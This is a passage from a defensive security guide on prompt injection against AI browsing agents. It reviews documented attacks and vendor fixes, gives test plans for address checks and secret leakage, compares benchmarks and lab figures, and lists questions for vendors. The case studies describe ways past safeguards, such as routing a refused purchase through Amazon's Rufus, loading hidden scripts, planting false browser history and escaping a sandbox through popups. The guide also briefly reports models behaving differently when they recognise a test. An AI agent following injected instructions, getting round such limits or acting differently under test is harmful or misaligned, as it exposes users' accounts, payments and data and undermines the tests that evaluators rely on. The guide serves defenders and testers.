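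In a second attack, Atlas filled a shopping basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it wouldn't press the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this limit and concluded that it was in the code. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus placed it at once because the request came from the customer's account, but incorrectly described the tablet it had bought as an Xbox.

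OpenAI's rule applied to a button, but it needed to protect the user's saved card. The glassware assistant could have the same problem if a supplier's website has a chat assistant that takes orders. The firm's simplest protection is to keep payment methods out of any account the agent can use.

Zenity reported both attacks in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them in February. Zenity writes that there is no patch because the weakness is inherent to agentic browsers. But an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, said the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". Both statements can be true, since an update can make these attacks harder without removing the weakness. Neither company has given retest results. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August for other reasons, and Gulf News' *Browser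 AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the same protections now apply to browsing in the ChatGPT app.

Zenity's conference work covered more than 20 flaws in products from five companies. Three more bear on protections discussed earlier:

- **Scripts in the page.** SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains how Zenity abused the Claude extension's ability to run scripts. Claude should block openly malicious code, so the researchers put theirs in a package on their own server and had Claude run an innocent-looking line that loaded it. A single email, and a request to summarise the inbox, led to the theft of the user's mail and the takeover of Slack and X accounts. According to Zenity, this also worked in the mode that asks before acting. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", and SecurityWeek described the attack as unpatched in August.
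- **Local programs.** Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge try to keep their agents away from programs on the user's own machine, and Zenity got past both blocks. Through Gemini it reached a notebook program that runs code, and so took control of the computer.
- **Browser history.** A web page can plant false entries in the browser's history, which some agents later read as facts about the user. On Atlas, this led the agent to give an attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history, so a fresh task doesn't remove them.

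### Mozilla's repair of Tabstack

Tabstack is a Mozilla service that browses the web for other developers' agents. In May 2026, Brave asked it to summarise a page containing invisible text. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, the agent went to another site, entered the conversation so far into a form, and submitted it. It never wrote the summary. Tabstack had an optional guardrail, a sentence from the developer describing what the agent may do, but it was off by default.

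Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes the repair in unusual detail. Mozilla decided not to look for malicious text and put a set of fixed rules between the model's decision and the browser:

1. The agent may fill in controls such as search boxes and date pickers.
2. It may not fill in free-text or sensitive fields, or submit a form containing data that it entered and nobody approved.
3. Even a search form may go only to the same host as the page it is on. If the software can't determine the page's host, it refuses.
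4. A developer can list trusted hosts where the first two rules don't apply, but the page and every address the form could submit to must be on the list. A separate setting turns the protection off altogether.
5. When the software blocks something, the explanation of how to allow it goes to the user and never to the model. Otherwise a hostile page could have the agent talk the user into switching the protection off.

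Mozilla also wraps page text in tags that mark it as external. It calls this boundary structural because ordinary code adds the tags. This description is only partly accurate, since the model may still ignore them.

Brave confirmed on 1 June that the fix stopped its attack. The rules still seem to leave two gaps. First, the agent in Brave's attack had already moved to the attacker's site. A field there labelled as a search box would submit to the attacker's own host, so it would pass the third rule. Second, Mozilla describes limits on forms but not on the URLs that the agent opens, which can carry the same data. No one has published a demonstration of either gap, and Mozilla may have other protections against them, but a team that copies these rules should cover both.

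### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's optional limit on ChatGPT's outgoing requests, through a feature unrelated to browsing that previews HTML code inside a chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains how the preview bypassed the limit.

The attacker's code could enter the preview through a crafted prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. The preview ran in a sandbox, and ChatGPT intercepted attempts to open new windows. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups, and a frame created inside the preview had an unmodified copy of the function that opens them. A window opened this way was outside both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode, so it could send the chat to an attacker or show a fake update that installed malware. In the desktop app, the attacker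 could steal the chat without the user clicking anything.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Popups are also a gap in OpenClaw's browser guard.

A week before Check Point's publication in November, another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview. It let a shared chat run code as if it came from ChatGPT's own website, with the victim's login, and take over the account. OpenAI had warned in its announcement of Lockdown Mode, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, that risk could remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

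### Which repairs held

| Case | What the vendor changed | Kind of repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Strips a link format and images from outside content | Fixed rule | SearchLeak reached the same data by another route |
| Comet, Reddit comment | Not published | Unknown | Incomplete after two attempts |
| Comet, local files | Bans file addresses | Fixed rule | Bypassed twice, with at least the first bypass closed |
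| BioShocking | Not published | Unknown | Fixed in Atlas and failed in Claude, according to LayerX |
| Atlas, WhatsApp and Amazon | An update to its protections | Unknown | Disputed |
| Tabstack | Limits forms and marks page text | Fixed rules, plus tags that the model may ignore | Stopped the original attack |
| Lockdown Mode | Closes the popup route | Change to the application | Patched |

None of the vendors has described its repair as retraining, so we can't tell from these cases whether retraining would have been harder to bypass. Failures of the fixed rules were more useful than failures of the undisclosed fixes, because each bypass revealed a specific omission that the vendor could correct. But a fixed rule can be too narrow to help much. Firefox's feature for summarising a page with an outside chatbot included the page's title in the user's request, and Mozilla apparently fixed this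 by shortening the title. According to the security blog Insinuator, an attack through such a short title is very unlikely, but a stranger's text still reaches the chatbot as if the user had written it.

A vendor's rejection of a report is weak evidence that the attack doesn't matter. Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* records that Opera closed a report about its AI browser as "Not Applicable" on 17 October 2025, said on 20 October that it had done so by accident, and had a fix in place by 21 October.

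### Common causes

In BioShocking, in Brave's attack on Comet and in Tabstack before its repair, the model's judgement was almost the only protection for the data, so these cases do not show layered protections failing. The other causes recur in products that did have several protections.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A check on one path only | WhatsApp in Atlas, popups in ChatGPT's preview, file addresses in Comet | A limit at a point that every path has to cross |
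| A trusted domain that forwards or publishes data | Teams in EchoLeak, Bing in SearchLeak, Reddit in Brave's attack on Comet | Permission for exact URLs and actions instead of whole domains |
| A filter tied to one language or format | English in Atlas, one link format in EchoLeak, unencoded data in CometJacking, page text in Comet's screenshots | A limit that works without reading the text |
| A second agent without the guard | Rufus, which placed the order for Atlas | No saved card or other standing authority in the account |
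| A rule that is only text in a prompt | The instruction in Atlas to ask before sending | The same rule in the harness's code |

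## Testing the protections and reading published results

A team can save every reported bypass as a test case, including the two that defeated Perplexity's ban on file addresses, and rerun them all after each update. A fixed rule usually needs only one run per case, so most of the work goes into finding unusual inputs. A model's responses vary, so the glassware firm has to run each of those tests several times and count how often the attack succeeds.

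### A test plan for each layer

To test the address check, the firm runs a harmless web server on an internal address and tries to make the agent contact it. The tester then looks in the server's log for the request, since a blind request may leave no trace in the chat.

| Test | Set-up | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Notations | The listener's address as a decimal number and in the IPv6 forms that contain an IPv4 address | Refusal |
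| Mixed name | A test domain with one public and one internal address | Refusal |
| Redirect | A public page that forwards to the listener, at once or after several hops | Refusal at the internal hop |
| Rebinding | A DNS server that returns a public address for the first one, two or three lookups, then the listener's | No connection to the listener |
| Username | A permitted host before an @ sign and the listener after it | Refusal |
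| Failed lookup | A DNS server that fails during the check and then recovers | Refusal |
| Ordinary sites | Public pages, some with normal redirects | The page loads |

Some IPv6 forms reach the listener only on networks that translate them, so for those the tester also has to confirm whether the check allowed or blocked the address. Testers should try each case through every route to the network, including clicks, forms, popups, attachments and shell commands. They should also try it with each optional setting turned on, since one such setting opened the gap in Pydantic AI's check.

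Fake secrets test both redaction and outgoing traffic:

1. Generate fake keys in the formats of the real services, and put a different one in each place: an environment variable, a command line, a settings file, an error message, a page in a logged-in account. A key that turns up later then identifies its own source.
2. Include awkward values, such as a key that ends in a hyphen or one that a tool returns in two pieces.
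3. Run ordinary tasks. Then search for the keys in the text that the harness sent to the model's provider, in the logs, and in outgoing requests and DNS lookups.
4. Send the keys out on purpose, first unchanged, then in Base64, reversed, and split over several requests, and record which versions the scan catches.
5. Mix in checksums and order numbers, and count how many the filter removes by mistake.

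A credential broker needs one more test, in which it holds a worthless key for a test service that redirects to the listener. The listener should not receive the key.

The firm can take hostile test pages from the live web, though many are alike. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they collected, and that 99% are direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. About 70% were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display, and 5,408 of the 12,075 from Common Crawl were in HTTP headers set by the sites' own operators. One example of each template therefore covers most of what an agent would ordinarily encounter. The firm then has to write attacks that suit its own agent, such as an ordering procedure that asks for last year's price, and try each in several wordings, since rewording alone can move a model's failure rate from 0% to 100%.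 It should run the pages through the harness's real converter, because the conversion affects how often models follow the injected instructions.

### Testing with the other layers off, then on

If the model refuses to open the metadata address, the request never reaches the address check, so the test doesn't show whether the check works. Testers can solve this by replacing the model with a short script that issues the attacker's tool calls. Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES in a similar way. Such tests are easy to repeat, and a new version of the model can't change their results.

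To measure the model's own resistance to injected instructions, the firm turns off the page classifier and the cleaning step and runs the test in a sandbox that holds only fake accounts. To measure the classifier, the firm feeds it saved pages directly.

The final test run needs every safeguard switched on, because one can weaken another. Anthropic describes such a case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports its tests of the model. Fable has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When one of them blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In the browser tests, 29 of 1,100 injection attempts succeeded. Twenty of those worked on Opus 4.8, the substitute for hacking requests, which took over in only 11% of attempts. Roughly one attack in six succeeded after a switch to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in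 100 when Fable handled the whole session. Part of the difference may be because testers first developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. But testing Fable and the hacking classifier separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Ordinary tasks alongside the attacks

An agent that refuses every request would resist every attack but do no useful work. The firm should therefore also run its normal work under the same settings as the hostile tests, and record how many tasks the assistant finishes, how many harmless pages the protections block and how often the assistant asks for approval.

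Zverev and colleagues point out that if no ordinary task in a test needs to move data between sites, a defence that blocks all such movement appears to have no drawback. Without a limit on user approvals, a defence could also score well by handing most decisions to the user. When Zverev and colleagues allowed at most eight approvals and made two rival defences ask the user wherever SPIDES's guarantees required it, SPIDES completed more tasks than either rival with every model.

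For the glassware assistant, good ordinary tasks would include finding delivery charges that appear only after a click, following a shop link with a harmless redirect, reading a news article that quotes an injection, and copying a price quotation from the mailbox into a draft at the user's request. Some runs should mix one hostile supplier with two honest ones, and the assistant passes these if it still produces a usable comparison of the honest two.

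### Available benchmarks

| Tool | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 office-style tasks and 629 attack cases, with simulated tools | Real web pages and browsers |
| WASP | Whether injections divert an agent that clicks and types on copies of websites | Attackers other than a site's users, and tasks that span several sites |
| BrowseSafe-Bench | Whether a detector tells hostile pages from harmless ones | What an agent does after reading the page |
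| MicroNet | Ordinary tasks and attacks across 28 linked websites, with every element labelled | Agents that work from screenshots, and sites without labels |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | Whether attacks from public contests work in coding, tool use and desktop control | A separate score for browsing |
| IPI-proxy | Whether an agent follows instructions added to live pages | Ordinary tasks, and attacks that adapt |

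None of these tests whether a fetch tool refuses internal addresses, so the firm needs its own listener for that.

AgentDojo and WASP are now mainly useful for comparing designs. The autumn 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI don't include scores on either benchmark in their sections on prompt injection. OpenAI dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models had scored close to the maximum. BrowseSafe++ is a successor to BrowseSafe-Bench.

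MicroNet, which Zverev and colleagues built to test SPIDES, is the most complete set of tests for browser agents because it includes hostile sites, users and advertisements, as well as tasks that legitimately cross between sites. The team wrote it for agents that receive pages as text, so agents that work from screenshots would need other tests.

IPI-proxy solves a practical problem. Most benchmarks host their own hostile pages, and an agent with an allow-list can't reach them unless the tester loosens the very rule under test. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, describe a program that sits between the agent and the web and changes pages on the way back:

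1. The agent requests a permitted page, and the proxy passes the request on unaltered.
2. When the page returns, the proxy picks one of 820 attack texts that the team collected from six earlier benchmarks and datasets.
3. It wraps the text as an HTML comment, as invisible text or as an ordinary paragraph, and inserts it at one of six places in the page.
4. The agent receives the changed page. If it obeys an instruction to contact the tester's tracking server, the server records the visit.

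Trying every attack text in every wrapping and place would take 14,760 runs, so a small firm would test a sample. The paper explains the tool but reports no attack results, so the firm would have no score from it to compare with its own. The texts are also public, and model developers may have trained against them. All six places are inside the HTML, so the tests don't cover HTTP headers.

The tracking server can also miss cases where the model obeyed an injected instruction, because its log stays empty if the firm's outgoing rules block the connection. The firm should therefore log the tool calls the model proposes, to test the model, as well as the requests that get out, to test the whole system. The tracking server works well with planted secrets, because a fake key in its log shows exactly what leaked.

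### What the laboratories publish

The table gives the autumn 2026 figures for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, along with a result for one of Google's models. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the rest, including Google's, come from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra.

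| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser use | Professional testers, against an older Claude | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Off | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, browser use | The same | The same | On | None |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | Attacks from public contests | Up to 15 per scenario | None specific to injection | 1.0% |
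| GPT-6 Astra, in-house test | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | Not stated | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Attacks from public contests | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan | Attacks from public contests | Up to 15 per scenario | Whatever the public service included | 9.2% |

Only the first two rows measure browser use. OpenAI's section on prompt injection gives no separate figure for browser use, and the Gemini result doesn't cover Google's Chrome agent, which has its own protections.

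"On" in the second row means auto mode, which uses detectors to inspect what tools return and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Under the same conditions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 either, but one succeeded against the older Fable 5. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, but both rely on a model's judgement, so they could share a weakness.

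The Gray Swan rows aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic reports 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810, and the safeguards differ. Gray Swan built the collection from attacks that contestants had aimed at particular models. Those models tend to do worse on it, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. A model's score can also change between versions of the benchmark. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 at its release failed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%, using a version with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios and counting replies from substitute models.

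A stronger attacker can raise the failure rate far more. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which Anthropic uses to test coding agents. Gray Swan trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, and Fable 5.1's from 9.26% to 56.87%, all of it through replies from Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well equipped, because it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Both versions had these advantages, so most of the change must come from the attacker.

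The browser figures come from a less demanding test, in which Anthropic took attacks that had worked against Opus 4.7 and ran them unchanged on newer models. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards failed in 1.4% of them. The fall from 1.4% to zero is not a measure of progress, because the attacker changed along with the models.

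OpenAI's 0.21% is also hard to interpret. It is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, but OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's attacks. Astra did much worse on the contest attacks, at 8.5%, although that figure allows 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

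Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge linked Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits covered general behaviour, not injection, but the same concern applies to injection tests. A firm can reduce this risk by testing on altered copies of real pages, with believable accounts and tasks.

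### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the firm runs 100 hostile trials and no attack succeeds. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, gives an upper limit of z² / (n + z²) for zero successes in n trials. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so the true attack success rate could still be as high as 3.84 / 103.84, or 3.7%.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 attempts. The table applies this formula to the upper limit on p from a test in which no attack succeeded.

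| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.038% | 32% |

The firm would need about 3,840 trials without a successful attack to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A small team can't run that many for every version of the model, which is another reason to put the most serious limits in code.

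Real attempts are seldom independent. The 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser test fell in ten of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. Repeating an attack therefore helped a lot in a few scenarios and hardly at all in the rest. For the same reason, the absence of successes in 1,100 attempts with auto mode is weaker evidence than it would be if the attempts were independent. Treating them as independent gives an upper limit of 0.35% on the success rate per attempt. When the calculation counts scenarios instead, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 3.4% of similar scenarios.

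A low success rate per attempt can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. Against the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's detectors cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors.

These limits account only for chance. They are valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and the two versions of Shade show how badly that assumption can fail.

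### Questions for a vendor

A buyer or reviewer can put these to anyone who sells a browsing agent:

1. Which model, software version and settings did you test, and are those the settings I get by default? Claude Cowork always runs Anthropic's injection detectors, for example, so the rate without safeguards describes a product that nobody can buy.
2. Who wrote the attacks, and could they revise them against this version? How many attempts did they have?
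3. How many scenarios were there, and in how many did at least one attack succeed?
4. What are the results with your safeguards off and on? How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete in each case, and how often did it ask for approval?
5. Can another model take over part of a session, and what is that model's success rate?
6. If the model did everything an attacker wanted, which actions would your code still prevent? Have you tested this by replacing the model's output?
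7. Do your address and destination rules cover redirects, clicks, popups, page scripts and DNS lookups? Which permitted sites could pass data on to a stranger?
8. Which secrets reach the model, its provider or your logs, and have you searched for planted ones?
9. Which bypasses have researchers reported in the past year, and who retested the fixes?
10. May we run our own hostile pages against the product, and will we get a log of the actions it proposed as well as those it carried out?
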